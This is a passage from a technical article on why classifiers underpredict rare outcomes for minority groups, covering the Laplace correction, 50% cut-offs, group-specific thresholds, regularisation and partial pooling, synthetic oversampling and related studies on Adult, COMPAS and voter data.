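Ordinary decision trees do not use the rule, which is optional and often called the Laplace correction in this setting. As *MOB-ESP and other Improvements in Probability Estimation* (2012) describes, they commonly estimate a probability by the plain share of a leaf's training records, $K/N$, and C4.5 labels its leaves the same way. The correlations that O'Neill and Costello report between small cells and a decision tree's underprediction therefore need another explanation.

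Another difficulty is that the rule of succession moves estimates towards 50%. When the target outcome is rare, this raises the estimates, most of all for the smaller group. Cunningham and Delany describe a similar pattern in human judgement, *illusory correlation*, in which people overestimate how often a rare outcome occurs in a minority. They contrast it with underestimation in machine learning. The rule was meant to explain this underestimation, but it fits the human pattern better.

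Tree models can also produce probabilities that are too high for a rare outcome. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, simulated data in which about 2% of cases were positive. They trained random forests after discarding most of the negative cases, then used a standard formula to correct for this. They found that nearly all the average predicted rates were above the true rate, and attributed part of the error to a bias in the individual trees towards the rare outcome. This result concerns average probabilities under one training procedure, so the models could still label too few cases positive. But it is evidence against any general claim that tree models underestimate rare outcomes.

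### What remains of the argument

Even without a prior, four out of four is still weaker evidence of a high rate than 16 out of 16. If the true rate were 50%, everyone in a sample of four would have the target about 6% of the time, and everyone in a sample of 16 about once in 65,000 samples.

The difference also matters when a modeller applies the rule of succession and the decision requires more than a bare majority. Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is above 90%. A cell in which everyone has repaid then passes only if it has at least nine records. The 16 majority members in the example would pass and the four minority members would fail, despite identical repayment rates. A lender who ranked applicants by the same estimates would also put the minority members lower.

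O'Neill and Costello's 2023 paper contains a separate argument about the 50% cut-off that does not depend on the rule of succession, so these objections do not apply to it.

O'Neill and Costello have since changed how they describe the rule's effect. In 2023 they called it a "systematic and directional statistical bias". In their 2026 paper, they write that the difference between large and small groups is "not a bias introduced by the method" but a rational result of having less information. They also make more use of the spread of plausible rates, comparing three positive cases in six with 51 in 100. Both samples suggest a rate near 50%. With a uniform prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 18% and 82% for the sample of six, and between about 41% and 61% for the sample of 100. Given the small sample, either label could be right for most people in the cell,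 which a single estimate of 50% does not show.

### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

The 2026 paper keeps the uniform prior and calls it the standard non-informative choice. That prior is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the target, but a modeller with a dataset knows the overall target rate, which is 12% in Bank Marketing. Under a uniform prior, a rate of 90% in a new cell is as plausible as a rate of 10%, and the estimate for an empty cell is 50%, about four times the overall rate.

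Quinlan (1991), in *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts*, tested how this assumption affects accuracy. He used the rule of succession to predict the error rates of small leaves, then compared the predictions with the leaves' actual error rates on new records. The rule gives a leaf with one training record a predicted error rate of 33%, whichever outcome the leaf predicts. If the leaf's conditions are unrelated to the outcome, and the outcome it predicts occurs in 6% of cases, its actual error rate will be 94%.

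He trained trees on 10% of each of six datasets, tested them on the other 90%, and repeated this 1,000 times. He then tried a version of the rule that replaced the 50% starting point with the error rate among similar training records. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual error for leaves of up to ten records that predicted the rarer outcome.

| Dataset | Share with the rarer outcome | Gap with the rule of succession | Gap with Quinlan's version |
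|---|---|---|---|
| SickEuthyroid | 6% | 42.2 | 21.1 |
| HighDistinction | 7% | 44.5 | 18.6 |
| LED3 | 10% | 40.0 | 17.2 |
| ComplexBE | 15% | 29.3 | 22.0 |
| Endgame | 26% | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Credit | 44% | 29.0 | 23.2 |

The rule did worst where the outcome was rarest, and the new starting point removed about half of the gap there. But for leaves that predicted the common outcome in SickEuthyroid, it widened the gap from 21.4 to 24.4 points. Quinlan also had no theoretical justification for the weight he gave to the similar records.

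Another reason to doubt the rule inside a decision tree is that it assumes the records in a cell are a random sample. The algorithm that builds the tree chooses splits that separate the outcomes well in the training data, so a leaf with four positive cases out of four may exist only because the algorithm searched for such a group. *Decision Tree Induction Systems* (2013) rejects the rule at the nodes of a tree for this reason.

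Corrections of this kind can still help. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* uses the Laplace correction to rank cases, citing earlier evidence of consistent improvements. However, *Combining Predictions under Uncertainty* (2022) found that the correction made predictions worse in groups of 100 randomly built trees, especially when the leaves were small, apparently because averaging over many trees had already corrected for the overconfident leaves.

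A common alternative gives the imaginary people the dataset's overall target rate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a version that adds enough people for about ten of them to have the target. If the overall rate is 20%, that means adding 50 people. The next table compares this with adding two people, at a rate of either 50% or 20%.

| Records with the target | No correction | Two people at 50% (rule of succession) | Two people at 20% | 50 people at 20% |
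|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% | 47% | 22% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% | 73% | 26% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 94% | 91% | 39% |

Unlike the rule of succession, the priors based on a 20% rate can change labels. With two imaginary people, the estimate for a cell with one positive record out of one falls below 50%, so the cell is labelled "no", as are cells with two out of three or three out of five. With 50 imaginary people, even a cell in which everyone has the target needs at least 31 records to be labelled "yes". A model with such a prior would miss positive cases mainly in small cells, where minority groups are concentrated. O'Neill and Costello set out to explain this pattern, but it requires a prior weighted towards "no", and theirs is uniform.

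## How a cut-off changes the number of positive predictions

A model can estimate every probability correctly and still predict too few positives. Suppose 100 people each have a 30% chance of having the target, and a model estimates exactly 30% for each of them. The estimates add up to 30 expected positives, but with a cut-off of 50%, the model classifies all 100 people as negative.

The cut-off effectively rounds every probability to 0 or 1. Suppose the dataset also contains 20 people who each have an 80% chance of having the target. The model predicts "yes" for all 20, although on average only 16 have it. Rounding down removes 30 positives and rounding up adds four, so the model predicts 20 positives when there should be about 46. When the target is rare, most probabilities are below the cut-off, so rounding down usually removes more positives than rounding up adds.

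O'Neill and Costello (2026) note that these labels are still the most accurate available. The undercount is a side effect of minimising errors, and unlimited data would not remove it.

In *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) argue that researchers have mistaken this effect of the cut-off for a defect in decision trees. They cite a simulation in which about 0.2% of cases were positive and none of a million cases had a true probability of being positive above 6%. With a 50% cut-off, even a model that predicted every true probability exactly would label every case negative.

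*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a commercial file of US voters. The file contains estimated probabilities for each voter's race and a label showing the most likely category. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the number of voters labelled African American was 28.2% lower than the number who reported that race. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this gap, and labelling each voter with the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9.

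Dong and colleagues also proved that the labelling step can distort the totals even when the probabilities are calibrated. The distortion is greatest when the features carry no information about the outcome and disappears when they identify the outcome perfectly.

### Why the effect is weakest in the smallest leaves

In their 2023 paper, O'Neill and Costello work out how the effect depends on the size of a decision tree's leaves. They assume that the records in a leaf are a random draw with target rate $p$, and that the tree labels a leaf positive only if more than half of its records are positive. For a leaf of $F$ records, the chance of a positive label is

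$$\sum_{k > F/2} \binom{F}{k} p^k (1-p)^{F-k}$$

With a target rate of 40%, a leaf of one record gets a positive label 40% of the time. A leaf of three needs at least two positive records:

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

In larger leaves, the share of positive records is usually closer to 40%, so it is less likely to exceed one half. The next table gives the shortfall relative to the true rate of 40%.

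| Records in the leaf | Chance of a positive label | Shortfall | Expected error for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 35% | 12% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 32% | 21% | 46.3% |
| 25 | 15% | 62% | 43.1% |
| 101 | 2% | 95% | 40.4% |

Larger leaves produce fewer errors but miss more of the positives. The cut-off has no effect on a leaf with one record because the estimate there is already 0% or 100%, but the labels in such leaves are effectively random. Of 100 new people, on average 40 have the target and 40 get a "yes", but only 16 are in both groups. The tree wrongly gives 24 people a "yes" and misses 24 positives, so the total number of "yes" predictions is right although 48 people have the wrong label. In a very large leaf, all 100 get a "no", so only the 40 people with the target have the wrong label.

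When the target rate is below half, people with rare combinations therefore suffer more from sampling error but less from this kind of underprediction. Adding the two effects together would be a mistake, because they do not both lower the number of positive predictions in small cells.

O'Neill and Costello come close to making this mistake. They conclude that the cut-off introduces a bias similar to the one they attribute to the rule of succession, and that both affect minority groups more severely. But their derivation shows that underprediction shrinks as small leaves become more common, so small leaves cannot explain any larger effect the cut-off has on minorities.

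A leaf with an even number of records can tie, and it then gets whichever label comes first in the software library's ordering, which is "no" if the labels are 0 and 1. This rule is from *Decision Trees*, the documentation of scikit-learn, the library used in the 2023 experiments. With a target rate of 40%, a leaf of two is therefore positive only if both records are, which happens 16% of the time. The chance is 18% for leaves of four or six. So the paper's claim that the chance always falls with leaf size holds only for odd sizes, and leaves of two have a shortfall of 60%. If a coin toss settled ties, leaves of two would be positive as often as leaves of one, and leaves of four as often as leaves of three.

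The random-draw assumption is a greater weakness, because a tree chooses its splits to separate the outcomes. Phelps and colleagues simulated ten records with one positive case and two features unrelated to the outcome. Trees grown until every leaf was pure predicted 17.6% too many positives on average. These trees favour splits that isolate a positive record at the edge of a feature's range, and the region they label positive then extends to that edge. With 50 records, the excess was 7.5%. The random-draw model better describes leaves that a tree cannot split further, such as cells whose members match on every feature.

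### Group size and target rate

A group with a lower target rate loses a larger share of its positives than a group with a higher rate, regardless of group size. In leaves of three, the predicted rate is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, so the ratio of predicted to actual positives is $3p - 2p^2$, which depends only on the target rate $p$.

Cunningham and Delany report target rates of 11% for women and 30% for men in the Adult dataset. If the leaves were random draws from each sex, the cut-off would have the following effect.

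| Records in the leaf | Predicted rate, women | Shortfall, women | Predicted rate, men | Shortfall, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 69% | 21.6% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 90% | 16.3% | 46% |

These shortfalls would be the same if women were two-thirds of the dataset instead of one-third. The shortfalls in the random forest's predictions are much smaller, at 25% for women and 17% for men, because the features in Adult are informative. For instance, many high earners are married or have degrees, and a tree can put them in leaves where high earners are the majority.

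Women in Adult are the smaller group and have the lower target rate. The same is true of white defendants in COMPAS, whose reoffending rate is 39%, compared with 48% for everyone else. A larger shortfall for the smaller group in either dataset is therefore no evidence that its size is the cause, since its lower target rate could also be the cause.

Two results suggest that the target rate matters more. Cunningham and Delany added an invented minority to two other datasets, and its underprediction was clearly worse than the overall figure only when they gave it a lower target rate. O'Neill and Costello found that, across many subsets of Adult, the target rate alone correlated at 0.50 with a decision tree's underprediction. Adding their sparsity measure raised the correlation only to 0.56, and in COMPAS it lowered it from 0.86 to 0.85. Most of the correlation they present as evidence for small-sample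 bias is therefore present without any measure of cell size.

When the target rate is above half, the cut-off produces too many positives. At a rate of 60%, leaves of one record get a positive label 60% of the time, leaves of three 65%, leaves of five 68%, and leaves of 101 about 98%. Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal in their voter file. Labelling undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, but it overcounted Asian voters in Hawaii and African Americans in Washington, DC, where each is the largest group.

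The reversal also shows how much the shortfall depends on which outcome is the target. Suppose the target in Adult were an income of $50,000 or less, which 89% of women and 70% of men have. In leaves of three, the same trees would overpredict this target by 9% for women and 12% for men, so men would appear to have the larger bias even though the labels are identical.

### Reporting probabilities instead of labels

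The simplest response is to report the probabilities without a cut-off. Dong and colleagues recommend this where possible, and it works well for estimating totals. But a bank must eventually approve or refuse a loan, so someone will still have to apply a cut-off.

Probabilities can also be right overall but wrong for particular groups. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes this problem in a model that detects values in news articles and political manifestos. About 90% of the sentences used to calibrate the model came from news. If manifestos express a value more often for reasons the model cannot detect, its average probability will be too low for manifestos and too high for news. The model will then underestimate the difference between the two groups, even though the total is right. The same could happen to a minority group in tabular data about people.

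Another option is to draw each label at random, so that a person with a 40% probability gets a "yes" 40% of the time. The expected number of "yes" labels then matches the sum of the probabilities, but the labels are less accurate. In North Carolina, random labels were right for 77.6% of voters, compared with 84.4% for the most likely label. O'Neill and Costello also object that random labelling treats identical people differently.

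Dong and colleagues got much better results by choosing all the labels together so that the totals matched the model's probabilities. Accuracy was 84.1%, and the totals differed from the self-reported ones by about half as much as with the most likely labels. But their method can also give different labels to two people with the same probabilities, which is harder to defend for loans than for population counts.

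### Setting the cut-off by the costs of errors

A 50% cut-off makes sense if a false positive is exactly as costly as a missed positive. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set out the general rule for a calibrated model:

$$\text{cut-off} = \frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false positive} + \text{cost of a missed positive}}$$

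If missing a positive is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be 20%. Software often uses a fixed cut-off regardless of how the two errors compare. Scikit-learn's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, describes the library's fixed 50% rule as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases".

Choosing a cut-off is difficult because the harms of wrong predictions are often uncertain and differ between people. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may be fatal but unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients disagree about how to weigh these harms.

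A cut-off based on the consequences of each kind of error also does not make the number of positive predictions correct. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of having the target, a cut-off of 20% would give all of them a "yes", though only about 30 would be expected to have it. "Yes" may be the right decision for each person, but 100 is a poor estimate of how many have the target.

Modellers who do not know how serious each kind of error is sometimes choose the cut-off that scores best on a performance measure. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* used F1, which does not count correct negatives. The chosen cut-offs were between 0.23 and 0.29, and false positives outnumbered missed positives by 28% to 83%. The scikit-learn documentation warns against choosing a cut-off on the training data. A fully grown tree gives most of its training records a probability of 0% or 100%, so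 almost any cut-off would look perfect.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

Lowering the cut-off only for the group with the lower target rate can equalise error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups with target rates of 50% and 30%. A shared cut-off of 0.50 misses 28.2% of the positives in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 reduces its share of missed positives to 26.6%, and the two groups' false positive rates become almost equal too, at about 27%.

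However, a model with equal error rates can still predict the wrong number of positives. Based on the error rates in the example, the model initially predicts about 31% too few positives for the second group and about 36% too many after the change.

The main objection is that separate cut-offs increase the total harm from errors. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that if the scores are calibrated within each group and errors do the same harm in each, the best cut-off is the same for all groups. In the example, someone in the second group with a 35% chance gets a "yes", while someone in the first group with a 45% chance gets a "no". Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that it is usually fairer to treat people with similar risks alike. Error rates will then differ whenever the groups have different distributions of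 risk, even if every individual estimate is accurate.

This objection has limits. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness but accepts different cut-offs where an error harms one group more than another. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that a bank might set different lending standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. If one group's scores are systematically too low, a lower cut-off for that group can also correct for this.

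The law may rule out separate cut-offs. The U.S. Code (2011) prohibits using different cut-off scores for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

A lower cut-off for all women raises the number of positive predictions for women as a whole, but it may still be wrong for women with a rare combination of features, such as young women in office jobs. To find out whether their scores are too low, a modeller would need outcomes for enough of them, and the dataset may contain only a few.

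## What happens when rare combinations are merged into larger groups

Few models estimate the probability for a rare combination of features only from cases with that combination. Modellers usually limit a model's complexity so that it does not fit chance patterns. These limits, called *regularisation*, make predictions for rare combinations more like those for common ones. O'Neill and Costello describe this as collapsing small subgroups into larger ones, and argue that minorities lose most because more of their members are in small subgroups. The size of the loss depends on how much the subgroup differs from the larger group.

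### How models merge rare combinations

Pruning a decision tree literally merges cells. If every leaf must have at least 20 records, the tree cannot split off a cell of four people, so those four get the prediction of a larger leaf.

A penalty on weights can reduce a feature's influence without removing it. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty to the training error that rises with the square of each weight, so a weight grows only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. A feature that ten people in 1,000 have can reduce the total error only slightly, so its weight stays small even if its effect on those ten is large. The *lasso* penalizes the absolute size of each weight instead and sets many weights to exactly zero.

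Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive how much of a feature's true effect survives. For ridge regression with uncorrelated yes-or-no features and no noise, the share is

$$\frac{nq(1-q)}{nq(1-q)+\lambda}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $q$ is the share of people who have the feature and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

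Stopping training early has a similar effect. A neural network starts with small random weights, and *gradient descent* adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. A pattern that many records share contributes more to that average, so the weights for it change faster. In the simplest linear case, the model has learned a share $1-e^{-tq(1-q)}$ of a feature's effect after time $t$.

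The table shows the share of the true effect that the model keeps under each of the four rules, using 1,000 records. For the lasso, the true effect is 1.

| People with the feature | Leaves of at least 20 records | Ridge, λ = 50 | Lasso, λ = 50 | Stopped after 1,000 steps of size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 83% | 80% | 92% |
| 100 | 100% | 64% | 44% | 59% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 9% |
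| 1 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

If the modeller adds a combination such as "female, under 25, office work" to the model, it is also a yes-or-no feature, and it is rarer than any of its parts. The penalty therefore has the strongest effect on the terms that would let the model treat a rare combination differently. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) also warns that standard regularisation in healthcare models is likely to remove features that matter only to a smaller group of patients.

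Larsson and Wallin confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 500 records and 1,000 features, 20 of which had the same true effect. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the one feature among those 20 that had the same value in 99% of records. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this bias against rare features in ridge regression, and dividing by the variance removes it in the lasso. But the estimates for rare features then vary more between samples. These results are for linear regression with a numerical outcome, and the sizes of the effects will differ for yes-or-no outcomes.

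### When merging helps and when it harms

Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 have the target, including three of the four people in one cell.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The cell's own rate | 3/4 | 75% |
| Uniform prior | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 67% |
| Partial pooling with a weight of 10 records | (3 + 2)/(4 + 10) | 36% |
| Full merging | 20/100 | 20% |

*Partial pooling* here means adding ten imaginary records to the cell, with positives at the larger group's rate. With four real records, the cell's own rate has 29% of the weight in the estimate. With 40 real records, it would have 80%, and 30 positives among them would give an estimate of 64%.

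The cell's true rate, which the modeller doesn't know, determines which estimate is likely to be closest. Over repeated samples of four, the merged estimate of 20% has a smaller average squared error than the cell's observed rate if the true rate is between about 7% and 45%. So merging can improve the estimate even for a cell that differs quite a lot from its group. With 100 records in the cell, the range shrinks to between 16% and 24%.

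The gains and losses look less even when the model has to give labels. Suppose the true rate is 20%. A label based on the cell's own four records, with ties counted as "no", would be wrong for 21.6% of new people on average, and the merged label of "no" would be wrong for 20%. If the true rate is 75%, the cell's own label would be wrong for 38% and the merged label for 75%. Merging lowers the error rate by less than two points in the first case and raises it by 37 in the second. It would still reduce total error if cells like the first outnumbered cells like the second by more than about 23 to one, so a merger can improve a model's overall accuracy while making its predictions much worse for a few people.

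Merging alone leaves the total number of expected positives at 20. Full merging lowers the expected positives among the four people from 3 to 0.8 and raises them among the other 96 from 17 to 19.2. A cell with a rate below 20% would gain expected positives. With a 50% cut-off, however, everyone in the merged group gets a "no", including the four people, who would have received a "yes" based on their own records.

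### How much subgroups really vary

Choosing a weight of ten means making an assumption about how much true rates differ between cells. If those rates follow a Beta distribution with mean $r$ and weight $m$, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/(m+1)}$. The next table shows what this implies for the cell with three positives out of four cases when the larger group's rate is 20%.

| Standard deviation of true rates between cells | Weight in records | Estimate |
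|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 1 | 64% |
| 23 points | 2 | 57% |
| 12 points | 10 | 36% |
| 7 points | 30 | 26% |
| 4 points | 100 | 22% |

A "yes" at the 50% cut-off is justified only if the standard deviation is above about 19 points.

A *hierarchical model* estimates this variation from all the cells together. If every cell of four had a true rate of 20%, chance alone would give their observed rates a standard deviation of 20 points. If the true rates also varied by 12 points, the observed figure would be 22.6. The model estimates this excess and sets the weight accordingly. Detecting such a small difference with any confidence would take roughly a hundred cells of this size. A dataset with only a few small cells therefore provides little evidence about how strongly to pool them.

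*Dynamic Hierarchical Empirical Bayes* (2018) applies the idea at several levels. Its method, designed for online advertising, divides bids first by one feature, such as the keyword, and then by others. Each group's estimate is a weighted average of its own data and data from the larger group containing it. Similarly, an estimate for young women in office jobs could draw on data from young office workers, whose estimate would draw on data from all office workers.

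*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to decide which groups in health data should receive an intervention. Separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups, so the model pulls each group's estimate towards the population mean. It then selects a group only if its benefit is likely enough to exceed a set threshold. This guards against chance findings, but a small group that really benefits more than average is less likely to qualify than a large group with the same benefit.

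O'Neill and Costello regard hierarchical models of subgroup rates as an important step, but they object that existing versions measure or guide fairness without any guarantee that holds for every subgroup's prediction.

Partial pooling can also replace pruning in a decision tree. *Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022) leaves the tree's structure unchanged and pulls each node's prediction towards the averages of the nodes above it. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues found that this substantially improved decision trees on many real datasets, even trees already regularised in other ways. They also showed that the method is equivalent to ridge regression on features built from the tree's splits.

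Their method divides each change in the estimate along a path by $1+\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of records in the parent node. For the young office worker in the invented table, the unpooled estimate goes from 50% for everyone to 70%, 60% and then 100%. With $\lambda$ set to 10, the changes of +20, −10 and +40 points become +13.3, −5 and +13.3, and her estimate is 72%. Because the divisor depends on the size of the parent node, her one-record leaf gets the same divisor as the four-record leaf for young men in office jobs, although the evidence for hers is much weaker.

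All these methods can go wrong when most subgroups are alike and a few are very different, because a single measure of variation cannot distinguish many small differences from a few large ones. Suppose 19 in 20 cells have a true rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 75%. The standard deviation is again 12 points, and a model with a Beta distribution would estimate about 36% for our cell. The correct estimate is 46%, because three positives in four are about 16 times as likely in an unusual cell as in an ordinary one, so the chance that ours is unusual rises from 5% to a little under half.

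### Two Dublin studies of underprediction

When Cunningham and Delany studied regularisation in 2020, they knew of no earlier research on how it relates to underprediction. They first compared two boosted models on the Adult dataset. In a boosted model, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. In the data, 11% of women are high earners. The model with five trees predicted 6%, and the model with 50 trees came closer but still predicted too few. Their accuracies were 85% and 86%, so a modeller who looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer the larger model.

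They then trained two decision trees on the COMPAS records, one with 30 leaves and one with 1,349. The training set had about 4,800 people, so the average leaf held about 160 people in the small tree and fewer than four in the large one. The small tree was more accurate on new defendants, but it underpredicted reoffending more, especially for white defendants.

Both experiments counted labels, and a 50% cut-off gives fewer positive labels in larger leaves even when everyone in them has the same true rate. The experiments show that simpler models missed more positives, but not how much of the increase came from merging people with different true rates.

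Cunningham and Delany compared seven kinds of classifier on two datasets of about 400 records each, one on wholesale customers and one on students' knowledge. They added an invented minority that made up 15% of the positive records and 30% of the negative ones. With the software's default settings, the three tree-based methods (a decision tree, a random forest and gradient boosting) either did not underpredict or slightly overpredicted. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network all underpredicted, more so for the invented minority.

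By default, the decision tree and random forest in this software keep splitting until their leaves are pure, so they do little of the merging that Cunningham and Delany suspected. The two researchers warned against concluding that trees are immune, because the software offers several ways to restrict a tree. Each test set also had only about ten or eleven minority members with the target, so one extra positive prediction would change the ratio by almost 0.1.

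A stronger penalty on the neural network's weights increased underprediction for the whole dataset. Predictions were worse for the invented minority than for the rest only when the minority's target rate was lower.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham followed this up in 2021 with a simulated dataset of 5,000 university applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with lower test scores and fewer admissions. They trained seven kinds of classifier and repeated each experiment 20 times. Adding random noise to the applicants' scores made underprediction worse, as did stronger regularisation in all four classifiers that allowed direct control of it.

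They argue that noise causes underprediction because only fairly simple models generalise well from noisy data. This is plausible, but noise also moves the true probabilities towards the overall rate, so even a perfect model would predict fewer positives with a 50% cut-off. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Imbalance also had the expected effect. Underprediction was worst when the overall target rate (varied from 10% to 30%) and the representation of the disadvantaged group (varied from 10% to 50%) were both at their lowest. However, the paper's notation for representation describes a target rate within the group, so the result is weak evidence that a group's size matters separately from its number of positives.

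### Synthetic examples as a repair

Blanzeisky and Cunningham first tried to reduce underprediction by including it among the criteria for choosing a model's settings. This improved it by only 2%. They had more success with adding artificial positive records for the disadvantaged group, which they produced in three ways:

- A variant of SMOTE, a common technique for rare outcomes, created new records by interpolating between real positive members of the group.
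- Another method copied rejected members of the group and changed their outcome to "admitted".
- The remaining method copied admitted applicants from the favoured group and changed their group.

Doubling the group's positive records in this way sometimes overcorrected by a wide margin. When the new records came from the favoured group, the ratio of predicted to actual positives ranged from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the make-up of the data. At 3.3, the model admits more than three times as many members of the disadvantaged group as it should.

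They then used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, to choose the number of artificial records. No method was best on every dataset. On one version of the simulated data, both copying methods brought the ratio close to 1, while SMOTE did little. Copying from the favoured group also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for positive and negative cases, from 60.3% to 62.8%. On the Adult and COMPAS data, all three methods reduced underprediction, but copying from the favoured group overshot by about 10% on Adult even after tuning.

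None of these methods adds evidence about the people who are missing. Interpolation reuses the few existing positive records, and changing outcomes adds positives that did not occur. Copying from the favoured group assumes that members of the disadvantaged group with the same scores would have had the same outcome. This is another way of merging the groups, so it also fails when the smaller group really differs. A ratio of 1 does not rule out this failure, because the ratio does not measure whether the right people get the positive predictions.

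### Trees grown until every leaf is pure

Without regularisation, a tree can err in the opposite direction and overpredict a rare outcome. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees*, prove that this can happen when the training set has one positive record and at least two negative ones. Their proof assumes at least two features, each spread evenly over a range and unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes that the tree grows until every leaf is pure and makes all its splits on one feature, which the algorithm chooses.

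The proof rests on the tendency, described earlier, to isolate positive records at the edge of a feature's range. Suppose ten records, one of them positive, lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tree splits halfway between neighbouring records. If the positive record has neighbours on both sides, the region that the tree labels positive covers 9.1% of the scale on average. If it is the lowest or highest record, the region extends to the end of the scale and covers 13.6% on average.

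With one feature, the positive record is at an end of the feature's range one time in five, and the average prediction is exactly 10%, the true rate. With two features, the record is at an end of at least one range 36% of the time, and the tree splits on that feature because a single split isolates the record. This raises the average prediction to 10.7%. With ten features, the same formula gives 13.1%. In the paper's simulations, trees that can split on more than one feature overpredict even more.

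Phelps and colleagues could not extend the proof to whole trees with several positive records, so they examined single splits. They checked every possible order of positive and negative records in datasets of up to 25 records, and the split overpredicted the rarer outcome on average in every case. With ten records, the average overprediction was 11.7% when one was positive and 1% when four were. Later splits in the same tree could still reverse the overprediction.

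The effect also appears in large datasets. In a 2024 simulation with a million training records and ten features that did influence the outcome, Phelps and colleagues found that pure trees overpredicted by 0.1% when half the cases were positive, 4% when 30% were, and 23% when 2% were. When the features were bell-shaped instead of evenly spread, the overprediction stayed below 4%. On real data about wildfires in Alberta, random forests predicted too many or too few fires, depending on the software and settings, and they conclude that the bias can go either way.

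The Dublin results are compatible with this. Both COMPAS trees in Dublin underpredicted, but the one with about 160 people per leaf did so more than the one with fewer than four. Decision trees do not always underpredict, since the default trees in the seven-classifier test, which keep splitting until their leaves are pure, did not. In a pure tree, no leaf merges records with different outcomes, so every probability is already 0% or 100% and a 50% cut-off changes nothing.

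The overprediction depends on gaps between records on a continuous scale. It may not occur in data where every feature has only a few categories, as in O'Neill and Costello's versions of Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. In those datasets, people in the same cell often have different outcomes, and further splitting cannot separate them into pure leaves.

### Gradient descent learns common patterns first

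In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study how a large and a small group affect a model trained on both. They split the training error into a majority part and a minority part, then compare the solutions for the total error with the "stereotypical" solutions, which account only for the majority.

Their main bound needs several assumptions:

- The slope and curvature of the minority part never exceed a small number $\tau$.
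- Wherever the majority part is nearly flat, its curvature in every direction is at least $\delta$ in size.
- The curvature of both parts changes gradually as the weights change.
- $\tau$ is less than one eighth of $\delta$ and below two further limits, and no solution lies too close to the edge of the region under study.

Each solution for the total error then has exactly one stereotypical partner, and the distance between their weights is at most

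$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

The paper's simplest example has one shared weight, $x$. The majority's error is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's is $0.01(x-c)^2/2$, which is lowest at $c$. The combined error is lowest at about $0.01c$, so the minority moves the weight only about 1% of the way from the majority's best value to its own, which is close to full merging.

The assumption about curvature limits what the bound can explain. If no majority member has a rare combination, a weight for that combination doesn't affect the majority's error. The majority's error then has no curvature in that direction, so the theorem doesn't apply. The bound therefore applies to groups that have to share weights, and doesn't show that a model with separate weights for a minority would ignore that minority.

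Bachoc and colleagues also prove that gradient descent needs at least $\ln(D/d)/\Lambda$ units of time to reduce the distance to a solution from $D$ to $d$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the total error. In the one-weight example, a model that starts at $-2c$ and takes steps of size 0.01 needs about 525 steps to reach the stereotypical solution and about 230 more to close 90% of the remaining gap. The bound on this last phase doesn't depend on the size of the minority, so it cannot explain why smaller groups should take longer to catch up, and evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

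Their tabular experiment used the Adult dataset and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The minority was high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training records. Accuracy on these women took 416% more training to reach 90% than accuracy on all the training records did, averaged over three runs.

This group consists of high-earning women, and accuracy for them is the share whom the model identifies as high earners. The delay could therefore come from the rarity of high incomes, the smaller number of women, or both. The experiment measured accuracy on the model's training records. A second experiment, with the boosted-tree program XGBoost, also included results for people outside the training data.

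| Training time | High-earning women, training records | High-earning women, new records | Everyone, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 86.8% |
| 38.0 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% | 86.2% |
| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 85.8% |

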